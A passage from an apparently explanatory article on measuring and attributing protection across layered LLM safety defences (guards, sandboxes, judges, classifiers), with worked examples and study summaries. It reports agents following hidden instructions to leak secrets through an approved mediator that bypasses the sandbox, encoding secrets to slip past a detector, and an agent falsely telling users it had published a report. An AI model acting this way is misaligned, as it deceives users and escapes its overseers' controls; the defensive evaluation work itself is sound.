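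The results show that an attacker can argue against a rule in the prompt. The review's claim would not affect a check in the application's code, and that check would write its own log entry, making the block much easier to attribute.

### A sandbox with a second way out

The agent's software often has several layers, and a block may be logged under the wrong one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested three of these layers on a coding agent. A guard checks each proposed tool call against fixed rules. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a running tool can use. The sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, so a mediator outside it sends requests that the guard has approved.

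The two main experiments had 110 and 300 runs. Singh and Srinivasa measured harm by examining the resulting files and messages, independently of the layers' logs. The table shows how many attacks did harm and how many harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Layers in place | Harmful attacks, first experiment | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful attacks, second experiment | Harmless tasks completed |
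|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone stopped all observed harm, but every harmless task that needed an upload failed. Adding the mediator made uploads work again but also let some attacks through. In those attacks, the agent followed a hidden instruction to send a secret to the approved address. The guard checked the message's destination but not its contents, and the mediator then sent it by a route that the sandbox doesn't control, so the sandbox itself hadn't failed.

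The setup in the last row adds a check that blocks any message containing a complete line from the file of secrets. The check stopped both leaks in the first experiment. It missed both in the second because the agent sent a secret value without the rest of its line.

The logs were less reliable than the outcomes because the test software refused some forbidden writes and uploads before they reached the sandbox, but recorded those refusals as sandbox blocks. A logged sandbox block therefore doesn't show that the sandbox blocked anything. Attributing blocks correctly would require logging refusals made before the tool ran separately from denials made while it was running.

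The detector for leaked secrets also made mistakes, missing three leaks in a separate set of 72 runs because the agent had encoded the secret. Two of those leaks were in runs protected only by the guard, so correcting the count raised the number of harmful attacks there from 2 of 6 to 4 of 6. Without the correction, the guard would have been credited with stopping two attacks that had succeeded.

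A further 80 runs used existing products, with SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. SafeAgents sends some calls to an LLM judge and blocks them if the judge gives no usable verdict, which happened in 12 runs. Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored, since a block caused by an error isn't evidence that the judge recognised an attack. With SafeAgents alone, 4 of the 8 scored attack runs did harm. Another 4 were unscored, so the true result could be anything from 4 to 8 of 12.

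Nobody had saved the judge's original replies, so the cause of the errors was initially unclear. When Singh and Srinivasa sent the judge the same inputs again, the same 12 cases failed because the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it returned a block verdict in every case. The token limit therefore probably caused the original errors, but the replay can't recover what the judge wrote the first time.

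A smaller comparison of 24 runs was missing the guard's decision journals. The attacks on protected files in that comparison always failed, even with no restrictions, so the absence of harm in the restricted runs doesn't show whether the restrictions work. All the experiments used one small model and tasks the researchers wrote themselves, with each task run twice per configuration. They show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

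The agent's own account could not replace the missing records. In 12 more runs, Singh and Srinivasa tested a stricter mediator that accepted only a fixed public message. It rejected both attacks and also both harmless uploads, which contained a line break in the wrong format. After each of the four rejections, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A later version that allowed this formatting accepted both harmless uploads and still rejected both attacks.

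## How should credit be divided when several layers could have stopped the same attack?

Even if a builder knows which layer stopped each attack, that doesn't settle how much protection each layer provides, because a later layer might have stopped the same attacks. Suppose a builder sends 100 attacks to an application with three layers in this order: the builder's gate (G), the provider's filter (P) and the model (M). The builder also uses shadow evaluation to record what every layer would have done with every attack. These are the results, with invented numbers:

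| Layers that would stop the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|
| G only | 5 |
| P only | 5 |
| M only | 10 |
| P and M | 30 |
| G and M | 10 |
| G and P | 0 |
| All three | 30 |
| None | 10 |

The system stops 90 of the 100 attacks. How much of the credit each layer gets depends heavily on the rule for dividing it.

### Three ways to count

If credit goes to the layer that acts first, the gate gets credit for every attack it can stop, which is 5 + 10 + 30 = 45. The filter then stops 35 of the 55 attacks that reach it, including 30 that the model would have stopped and 5 that only the filter could have stopped. The model gets credit for the remaining 10 blocked attacks.

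Removal loss gives much smaller numbers. Without the gate, only 5 more attacks would succeed, because another layer would stop the other 40 that the gate catches. The filter's removal loss is also 5, and the model's is 10. These losses add up to only 20 because at least two layers would stop each of the other 70 attacks.

The Shapley value averages a layer's contribution over every possible order. The formula dates from 1953, and *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, gives it as

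φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of layers, v(S) is the number of attacks that a group of layers S stops, and the sum covers every group that excludes layer i. The part with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the layers in S come before layer i. Three layers have six possible orders:

| Order | Gate | Filter | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
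| G, P, M | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| G, M, P | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| P, G, M | 15 | 65 | 10 |
| P, M, G | 5 | 65 | 20 |
| M, G, P | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| M, P, G | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 | 40 |

When one layer is enough to stop an attack, Shapley values can be computed with a shortcut: the layers that would each stop it split the credit equally, because each is equally likely to come first in a random order. The gate gets 5 + 10/2 + 30/3 = 20, the filter gets 5 + 30/2 + 30/3 = 30, and the model gets 10 + 30/2 + 10/2 + 30/3 = 40. Shapley values always add up to the system's total, here 90, and a layer that never adds anything gets zero.

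| Rule | Gate | Filter | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted first | 45 | 35 | 10 | 90 |
| Removal loss | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |

The gate ranks first by first-to-act count and last by Shapley value, and the model's ranks are reversed. If the model ran first, its first-to-act count would rise from 10 to 80 and the gate's would drop from 45 to 5, but the layers would still stop the same 90 attacks.

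### Which decision each count serves

First-to-act counts describe the work each layer does in the current order. A builder can use them to see how many model calls the gate saves, for example. Zhang and colleagues calculated the guard's share of refusals from such counts. They are a poor way to compare vendors because they favor whichever product runs first.

Removal loss is the right number for deciding whether to drop one layer. Without the gate, 5 more attacks in 100 would succeed, and the builder can weigh that against the gate's price and the harmless requests it blocks. Most of the evaluations surveyed in *Deletion Is Not Substitution* use some version of removal loss.

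But a builder can't add removal losses together. Dropping only the filter would lose 5 stops, and dropping only the model would lose 10. Dropping both would lose 45, because either one could have stopped the other 30 attacks without the other.

Shapley values are better suited to dividing a fixed amount, such as a shared security budget, among the teams or vendors responsible for the layers. They take backups into account and don't depend on the current order of the layers. However, they don't show which layers to keep. If the builder can keep only the model and one other layer, the filter looks better than the gate because its value is 30 rather than 20, but the model would stop 85 attacks with either one. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that when such values were used to choose attacks for improving a defence, the attacks with the highest individual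 values did not necessarily form the best set.

Shapley values can also reward duplication. If the gate's vendor split its product into two identical gates, each would get 13.3, raising their combined credit from 20 to 26.7 without stopping any more attacks. Each copy would have a removal loss of zero, which would reveal the duplication.

Randomness causes a smaller problem. If a model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it, Shapley values from fresh runs may not add up exactly to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to parts of a prompt, describes two partial remedies. Storing one result for each combination makes the values add up but hides the randomness. Averaging repeated runs makes the values vary less but doesn't guarantee an exact total.

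### Why layers miss the same attacks

In the worked example, the gate misses 55% of attacks, the filter 35% and the model 20%. If the misses were independent, 0.55 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 3.85% of attacks would get past all three layers. The actual figure is 10%, more than twice as high.

Most of the excess comes from the filter and the model, which miss 15 of the same attacks, when only 7 would be expected if their misses were independent. The gate and the filter miss 20 of the same attacks, close to the expected 19.25. A builder who wants to reduce the overlap should therefore start with the filter and the model.

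Software engineers met this problem long before LLMs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, probably because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. A newer experiment with programs written by twelve AI models found the same pattern. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

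Safety layers can share blind spots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a judge built on the same model family as the system it checks may be fooled by the same input. It also gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which an input classifier and an output classifier may both fail to parse.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap among five layers that check an agent's proposed actions: a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four LLM judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5. All five evaluated the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked.

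The rule layer missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, close to the observed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. These figures count an action referred to a person as caught. If referrals count as misses, all four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rule layer combined with any one judge missed only 7 to 14.

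Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. With referrals as misses, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. The worked example's three layers are worth about 2.1. The lowest possible value for those three is about 1.5, not 1, because their miss rates differ.

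Using judges from different vendors didn't solve the problem of overlapping errors. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its errors overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude judges' errors overlapped with one another.

A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it would add to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Summed over the four possible groups of three, the original rule layer caught 86 actions that the group had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. Both totals include repeats, since several groups can miss the same action.

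This is good evidence that judges share errors, but weaker evidence that patterns and judges are independent. Yang found no correlation between patterns and judges but couldn't rule one out, and all three sets of actions came from the project that built the rule layer. On the one set outside the patterns' intended domain, the rule layer missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked. On another team's shell commands, it overlapped with the judges much more. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the layers. Combining different kinds of layer is sensible, but each has to work well against the attacks in question.

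### Hard attacks and layers that affect each other

Layers can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, optimizing the attack separately for each one. The same requests tended to succeed against different safeguards. One safeguard, a guard model, blocked nearly everything. Among the other six, the average correlation between successes was 0.585, but it fell to 0.171 after Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard.

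Attack difficulty explained 71% of the association on Vicuna, but only 34% on a model that refused more readily. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. When two layers fail together, replacing one may not fix the problem, because the attacks may be hard for the replacement too.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether results from separate layers predict how the assembled system performs. When they tested six safeguards separately, excluding the guard model, all six failed on 47% of requests. When the attack targeted the six together, it succeeded on 57%. The strongest single safeguard had a 65% attack success rate, so combining the six lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the expected 18.

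The discrepancy was even larger for harmless requests. Of 100 requests, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested separately, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its prompt, so combining them can produce refusals that neither produces alone.

Adding layers can also interfere with ordinary work. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested combinations of defences against indirect prompt injection on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks designed for the complete system succeeded 8.0% of the time against both a stack of two defences and a stack of four, but the agent completed less of its legitimate work with four. In one case, the agent finished a required transaction under each defence separately but produced a malformed tool selection when all four were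 active.

The arithmetic in the worked example is therefore reliable only if each layer would give the same verdict regardless of which other layers are present. Otherwise, the builder has to test the combinations of layers directly.

### Testing one group of defences at a time

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (June 2026), Maiorano attributed results to defences by building four small programs that imitated an LLM application without running a model. The first had no defences. The second had only a refusal filter, which rejected any request that matched one of eight patterns. The third had only budget controls: a cap on response length, a restriction to one permitted model, and a limit of five requests per second from each network address. The fourth had all of these defences, plus a login requirement for its list of tools and a step that removed credentials and personal data.

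A scanner attacked each application with 17 templates covering five risks listed by OWASP, a software security community. It recorded a finding whenever a response showed a vulnerability. One template could produce several findings because the scanner tried it at several addresses.

| Risk | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
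| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency (unprotected tools) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leak of the system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Ten repetitions gave identical counts because the programs always responded the same way. Maiorano credits the refusal filter with closing the jailbreaks and system-prompt leaks, and the budget controls with closing the disclosures and unlimited consumption. But the application with only budget controls had no jailbreak or system-prompt findings either, even though nothing in it detects those attacks.

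The rate limit was the cause. The scanner sent all its attacks in one session, and once it used up its allowance, later requests got an error regardless of content. The limit also cut off the multi-step disclosure attacks, but the program would still have revealed its secrets to anyone who sent requests slowly enough. Maiorano points out that a builder who later relaxed the limit for heavy users would unknowingly bring the leak back.

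The rate limit distorted a second experiment even more. Maiorano collected 60 attack templates and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each. At first, the application with only budget controls and the one with all defences appeared to block 98% to 100% of these prompts. Nearly all of those blocks occurred because the test sent requests fast enough to trigger the rate limit. After Maiorano added a 300-millisecond pause between requests, the budget controls blocked none. The full set of defences blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the paraphrases, the same as the refusal filter alone.

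The slower test also showed how narrow the refusal filter was. It blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks (20%) and 5 of 100 paraphrases (5%). For system-prompt leaks, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of 40 paraphrases. The samples are small, but the filter was clearly much weaker than its perfect score in the first experiment suggested. Most of the jailbreak templates in that experiment corresponded to one of the filter's patterns.

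Maiorano also describes the budget controls as resistant to paraphrasing. This is true only in the sense that paraphrasing could not reduce the number of attacks they blocked, because they blocked none of the originals at the slower speed.

### Why the real model's contribution stayed hidden

Maiorano then placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences. This application blocked 6 of the 60 originals and 5 of the 300 paraphrases, the same as the filter alone. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable in this setup, but acknowledges that the test couldn't isolate the training's effect.

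The filter ran first, so the 11 prompts it blocked never reached Gemini. Gemini might have refused all 11, in which case the filter's removal loss would be zero, or it might have answered them all. Maiorano would have had to run Gemini without the filter to find out.

The result for the 349 prompts that did reach Gemini may also be unreliable. The test counted a response as blocked only if it contained a fixed phrase from the filter's refusal message or came with one of two error codes. If Gemini refused in its own words, the test would have counted the attack as getting through. Maiorano would therefore need both to remove the filter and to use a judge that recognises differently worded refusals.

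### Testing every combination

Maiorano's four applications don't provide enough data to apply the credit rules. If the defences are divided into three groups (the filter, the budget controls and the two additions), there are eight possible combinations, and Maiorano tested four. Nobody tested the full set without the filter, so the filter's removal loss is unknown. Only the full set closed the excessive-agency risk, but this doesn't show that the whole set was needed, since the login requirement might have been enough by itself.

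A full factorial design tests every combination of layers on and off, so it can detect interactions, where the effect of one layer depends on which others are present. With k layers it needs 2ᵏ combinations, which is 8 for three layers but 64 for Maiorano's six separate controls.

Testing several models and repeating each test multiplies the number of runs needed. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested six defences against attacks on an agent's memory. With nine models, seven conditions (each defence alone, plus no defence), two kinds of session and 40 repetitions, the experiment took 5,040 runs. Testing all 64 combinations of the defences would have taken 46,080 runs.

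A fractional factorial design requires fewer tests because it covers only a planned subset of the combinations, such as half (a half-fraction) or a quarter (a quarter-fraction) (Rocke, 2025, *Fractional Factorial Designs*). An example in MathWorks' *Fractional Factorial Designs* covers seven on–off factors in 8 runs instead of 128. Maiorano suggests this kind of design, including the Plackett–Burman version, as the natural next step for larger sets of defences.

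The drawback is confounding, meaning the results can't separate one effect from another. Rocke gives an example in which every hot run of a chemical process uses 1.0% catalyst and every cooler run uses 1.5%. If the yield changes, nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst was responsible. In the eight-run design, each factor's own effect is confounded with interactions between pairs of other factors.

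Engineers often accept this because they expect most interactions to be small, an assumption that ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the sparsity of effects principle. It is a poor assumption for safety layers because two layers that can stop the same attack interact, so adding the second achieves less if the first is already there.

The worked example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose the builder tests only four of the eight combinations: each layer alone, which stops 45, 65 and 80 attacks, and all three together, which stop 90. The usual estimate of the gate's effect is the average with the gate minus the average without it:

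(45 + 90)/2 − (65 + 80)/2 = −5.

The gate appears to help the attacker, although it never lets through an attack that another layer would have stopped. If the builder had tested the other four combinations instead, the estimate would have been +40. All eight combinations together give +17.5, the average of what the gate adds to each combination of the other layers (45, 15, 5 and 5). The Shapley value is 20 because it weights the same four numbers differently.

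Fractional designs can still screen a long list of layers for the few with large effects. The builder can then test every combination of those few. When no layer changes what another receives, the builder can skip most of this work and calculate the result for every combination from one set of shadow verdicts. Rate limits, rewriting and warning labels most need testing in combination.

### A calculation with all 128 combinations

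*WAPP* (2026) reports exact Shapley values for seven components, calculated from a full factorial test. WAPP is a web firewall that learns from live traffic what normal requests look like and then blocks anything else. An attacker can poison this process by sending malicious requests while the firewall is learning. The seven components are signals that help WAPP decide which traffic to trust and which characters its rules should permit. They filter training data rather than stop attacks on an LLM, but dividing credit among them is the same problem.

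The researchers tested all 128 combinations of the seven signals on one dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned training records. Their effectiveness score combines the share of attack requests that the learned rules admit with the share of rules that admit at least one attack. A score of 1 means no rule admits an attack. The score rose from 0.5288 with no signals to 0.9000 with all seven, a gain of 0.3712 to divide among them.

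| Signal | Score with this signal alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Permit a special character only if it is in at least 90% of values | 0.7433 | 0.1494 |
| Drop traffic that the existing firewall has flagged | 0.7273 | 0.0968 |
| Learn only from successful requests | 0.7273 | 0.0968 |
| Require many source addresses | 0.5692 | 0.0094 |
| Require many observations | 0.5692 | 0.0094 |
| Require traffic spread over time | 0.5692 | 0.0094 |
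| Cap the traffic from each address | 0.5288 | 0.0000 |

The seven values add up to 0.3712. Removal tests would have given a very different impression. Removing the special-character rule lowered the full score from 0.9000 to 0.7740, but removing any other single signal did not lower it.

Adding either the attack flags or the success requirement raised the score from 0.5288 to 0.7273, but adding both also gave 0.7273, so they were redundant on this dataset. A test that removed one at a time would make each look unnecessary, and a builder who then removed both could lose a substantial benefit. Their equal Shapley values correctly show that the function they share is important, but not that either one alone would be enough.

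The values also don't show which combination is best. The special-character rule scored 0.9091 when combined with either of those two signals, slightly more than all seven together. Adding the time requirement to the special-character rule lowered the score from 0.7433 to 0.7193, even though the time requirement has a positive Shapley value. The researchers kept all seven for their analysis because the full set scored 0.9000 against each of five attacker profiles, and a smaller set chosen for one profile might not do as well against the others.

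The effectiveness score also leaves out harmless requests. The special-character rule received the most credit, but it caused many false alarms in a separate live test. With WAPP's default settings, the firewall blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one application and every legitimate comment in another. A builder could use the same 128 combinations to calculate a second set of Shapley values for harmless requests blocked, then compare how much each signal contributes to stopping attacks and to causing false alarms.

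## Why can switching a layer off misstate what it contributes?

Suppose an application's lightweight filters settle the easy cases and send 100 doubtful inputs to a classifier. Of these, 97 are attacks and 3 are harmless. The application blocks any input the classifier labels malicious. It releases an input labeled benign only if a separate release rule also permits it. That rule permits only 2 of the 100 inputs, and both are attacks.

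A perfect classifier would label the 97 attacks malicious and the other 3 inputs benign. The application would still block all 100, because the release rule doesn't cover the 3 benign inputs. A one-line program that always outputs "malicious" would produce the same result. No classifier could do better, and a poor one could do worse by releasing one or both of the 2 attacks that the rule covers.

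If we switch off the perfect classifier in a fail-open application, all 97 attacks go through and the classifier looks indispensable. A fail-closed application would instead block all 100 inputs, making the classifier look useless. The difference comes from how the application treats an input without a verdict, not from how well the classifier judges.

Removal loss is easier to interpret when every layer receives the same inputs. The classifier here is a routed stage, so other parts of the application control which inputs it receives and whether its outputs have any effect.

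### Four experiments under one name

In an ablation, researchers disable part of a system to see what it contributes. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, first posted in October 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four operations that researchers call ablations in their papers.

| Operation | What changes | What stays in place | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The stage stops running and its inputs go elsewhere | The other layers, though they may receive different inputs | What the system loses along with the stage and the rules built around it |
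| Constant substitution | Every verdict becomes "malicious", or every verdict becomes "benign" | Routing, thresholds and release rules | How much the stage's verdicts can matter |
| Repair | One fault in the stage | Everything else | Whether the system improves when the stage does |
| Transplant | A different classifier takes over the stage | The stage's position and the rules around it | Whether a better classifier would help there |

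Of the four, only deletion leaves the experimenter to decide what happens to the stage's inputs. The system can allow them, leave them unresolved, or follow the fallback the developers wrote for when the stage is unavailable.

Commercial guardrails differ on this too. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a guardrail that is fail-closed by default, so an application gets an error if it can't reach the guardrail's server, but a setting can make it fail-open. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes three settings for DefenseClaw, which is fail-open by default both when its gateway is unreachable and when the gateway returns an unusable response. A tester who measured these products by disconnecting them could conclude that attacks fail without the first and succeed without the second, but that difference would reflect only their default settings.

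A similar problem arises in research on the insides of neural networks, where researchers often disable a component by setting its output to zero. The rest of the network may never have received a zero there, so some of the damage comes from a misleading signal and not from the loss of information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead replaced the output with the constant that does the least damage. On a task where the small language model GPT-2 fills in a name, the median component's importance measured this way was only 11.1% of the estimate from zeroing.

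Statisticians sometimes shuffle one variable in a dataset to see how much a model depends on it. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrestricted shuffling distorts the result because it makes the model extrapolate to inputs it wouldn't normally receive. Deleting a routed stage can likewise give the rest of a safety system inputs that it wouldn't normally receive.

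### The most a routed stage can contribute

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş derive a limit on what a stage's verdicts can achieve. Let B be the set of inputs routed to the stage, and A the subset that a "benign" verdict can release. A contains harmless inputs, A_ben, and attacks, A_mal. The system blocks every input in B that is outside A, whatever the verdict. If |A| means the number of inputs in A, then

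decisions that the verdicts can change ≤ |A|,

gain over always answering "malicious" ≤ |A_ben| ≤ (1 − π)|B|,

where π is the share of attacks in B and the gain is the number of additional correct decisions.

A classifier that always answers "malicious" blocks everything in B. Different verdicts can change that result only by releasing inputs in A. Releasing a harmless input adds a correct decision and releasing an attack removes one, so the best possible classifier would release all of A_ben and none of A_mal.

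In the opening example, B has 100 inputs, π is 0.97, A has 2 inputs and A_ben has none. Because of the release rule, a better classifier could add no correct decisions, even though three of the inputs in B are harmless.

A stage should also beat the constant answer "benign", which releases everything in A. The stage's real verdicts can improve on that only by blocking attacks in A, so the gain is at most |A_mal|. The gain over the better constant answer is therefore at most the smaller of |A_ben| and |A_mal|.

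A builder can find all these numbers with two runs on labelled inputs. The first run uses the system as it is, and the second sets every verdict from the stage to "benign". The inputs from B that get through in the second run make up A. The builder doesn't need a third run for a stage that always answers "malicious", because the system would then block all of B.

The limit holds under three assumptions. The release rule may use the verdict's class, "malicious" or "benign", but not a confidence score. Decisions about inputs outside B must not depend on the stage. The system must not use information from one input to set its routing or thresholds for a later one.

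Some deployed designs break these assumptions. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, Cunningham and colleagues combine the scores of the probe and the larger classifier, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the second classifier's decision alone doesn't determine the outcome. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a defence for agents that tracks violations over the last 20 actions. If more than 30% were violations, it scrutinises later actions more closely. It can also take away some of the agent's tools after detecting an attack. Deleting a layer from this defence could change how it treats inputs that the layer never received.

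The limit also counts a released attack and a blocked harmless request as equally bad. A builder who considers one much worse would need to weight the two counts differently.

### Switching off BARBICAN's classifier

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş applied the four operations to BARBICAN, a fail-closed gateway that screens tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol. Their own research group built the gateway, so they could see every internal decision, but they also chose which interventions to run. They report all the runs and have released the records. Their unmodified run matched the gateway's earlier evaluation on every prompt.

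BARBICAN first checks prompts with text patterns and a semantic stage that scores how closely a prompt resembles known attacks, then sends borderline prompts to a small neural classifier called the arbitrator. The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. In the unmodified run, 7,453 prompts reached the arbitrator, and only 237 of them were harmless. The arbitrator labeled 1,342 prompts benign, but BARBICAN released only 12 of those, all attacks, and blocked the other 1,330.

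| Experiment | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Delete the arbitrator and treat its inputs as allowed | 674 |
| Delete it and leave its inputs unresolved | 135 |
| Delete it and use BARBICAN's own fallback | 12 |
| Fix its verdict at "malicious" | 12 |
| Fix its verdict at "benign" | 140 |
| Repair it | 55 |
| Put Prompt Guard 2 in its place | 16 |
| Put Prompt Guard 2 in the semantic stage instead | 1,015 |

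The three deletions all switch off the same classifier, but their measured effects differ 56-fold. An ordinary ablation table would have reported the largest. Of the 674 changes, 673 made the result worse, and the gateway's recall (the share of attacks it blocked) fell from 80.67% to 75.29%. A reader of that table would naturally credit the arbitrator with those 5.4 points.

Most of that credit would be wrong. This deletion moved all 7,453 prompts from "under review" to "allowed", so the rule that blocks unresolved reviews no longer applied. A later step re-examines allowed requests, and it blocked 6,767 of these and let 686 through. Of those 686, 12 had also got through before the deletion, so it changed 674 decisions. A weaker later step would have made the arbitrator appear more valuable.

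Replacing the arbitrator's verdict with a fixed answer gives a much smaller figure. Always answering "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, so the fixed answer did better than the arbitrator. Always answering "benign" changed 140 decisions, all for the worse. These 152 prompts are all the ones the arbitrator's verdict could release. None was harmless, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have done better than always answering "malicious".

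### Better classifiers in the same position

A wrong setting in the arbitrator's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, inserted markers for unknown text between words. This lengthened one input from 29 tokens to 51.

Correcting the setting raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855 on the full test set. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The repaired arbitrator's AUC was 0.789 on the prompts that BARBICAN routed to it.

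Although the repaired arbitrator was a much better classifier, the gateway's recall fell slightly, from 80.67% to 80.34%, and it blocked the same number of harmless prompts as before. The arbitrator answered "benign" 2,747 times, about twice as often as before the repair. About 7% of those answers were correct, up from 1%, but BARBICAN still blocked all of those harmless prompts. It also released 53 attacks instead of 12. The arbitrator's answer could change the outcome only for prompts that were all attacks, so answering "benign" more often could only release more attacks.

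Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested whether a stronger classifier would have helped by replacing the arbitrator with Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.916 on the routed prompts, compared with 0.368 for the faulty arbitrator on the same machine. It correctly classified 202 harmless prompts as benign, but BARBICAN released none of them. The replacement improved 12 decisions and worsened 4, a difference that could be due to chance.

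In the semantic stage, the same classifier changed 1,015 decisions, improving 577 and worsening 438. Recall rose to 81.31%, and the share of harmless prompts blocked fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. The semantic stage's scores help decide which prompts BARBICAN sends to the arbitrator and which it settles earlier, so a classifier there has far more influence.

Using Prompt Guard 2 in both positions lowered recall to 75.94%. The new semantic scores satisfied a release condition that had never been met before, so 735 of the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts took effect, and most of them were wrong. Upgrading one stage can therefore change what another stage is able to release.

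A second test set, drawn from public collections, shows that the concentration of attacks isn't the only cause. Attacks made up only 44% of the inputs that reached the arbitrator in that set. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 114 harmless inputs as benign, but the release rules still blocked all of them.

BARBICAN caught only 31.2% of the attacks in that second set, while Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% and blocked about the same share of harmless inputs as BARBICAN. About 82% of the main test set came from the project's own prompt generator, which may explain why BARBICAN did so much better there. BARBICAN is a good example of how attribution can go wrong, but its numbers shouldn't be taken as typical of other gateways.

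### When deletion gives a reasonable answer

Deletion isn't always misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers, using stored scores for the same 25,000 prompts. Prompt Guard 2 blocked prompts with high scores, allowed those with low scores, and sent those in the uncertain range between to Llama Guard 3. If Llama Guard 3 labeled a prompt benign, the cascade released it unless its Prompt Guard score was in the upper part of that range.

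Llama Guard 3 received 3,541 prompts, 47.75% of them attacks. Its "benign" verdict could release 2,009 of the prompts, including 1,231 harmless ones, so it had many opportunities to contribute.

| Change to Llama Guard 3 | Decisions changed | For the worse | For the better | Net correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it and allow its inputs | 2,253 | 1,533 | 720 | 813 |
| Always answer "malicious" | 1,288 | 1,130 | 158 | 972 |
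| Always answer "benign" | 721 | 620 | 101 | 519 |

Deleting Llama Guard 3 and blocking its inputs gives the same result as always answering "malicious". All the experiments show that Llama Guard 3 makes a substantial contribution. It makes 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would, which is 79% of the theoretical maximum gain of 1,231.

The researchers also used the simulation to vary which prompts reached the second classifier, in groups of 3,000. When at least 97% of a group were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions over the better constant, which was to block everything. ProtectAI v2, another public classifier, gained 31 to 52, even though its AUC on those prompts was 0.95 to 0.98. It made those gains only after the researchers chose a new threshold for each group, using labelled data that a deployed system might not have.

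With its ordinary threshold, Llama Guard 3 did worse than the better constant once attacks made up more than roughly 74% to 88% of its inputs, depending on the release rule. A threshold that suits ordinary traffic can work poorly after earlier layers have removed most of the harmless requests.

Deletion can also make a stage look less influential than it is. Fail-open deletion changed over nine times as many decisions as substitution when the release rule covered a tenth of the routed prompts, but only 24% to 68% as many when the rule covered all of them. So a builder can't correct a deletion figure by assuming it is always too high.

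These results come from a simulation, and the examples with balanced traffic all depend on the researchers' own test set. But Anthropic's production classifier suggests that routed stages could contribute a great deal. In a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, while the full system flagged only 0.05%. About 99% of the exchanges that reached the second stage would therefore have been allowed to continue. Blocking every exchange the probe sent on would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system. Most of those were presumably harmless, so the system needs the second stage to clear them.

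### What 19 defences report

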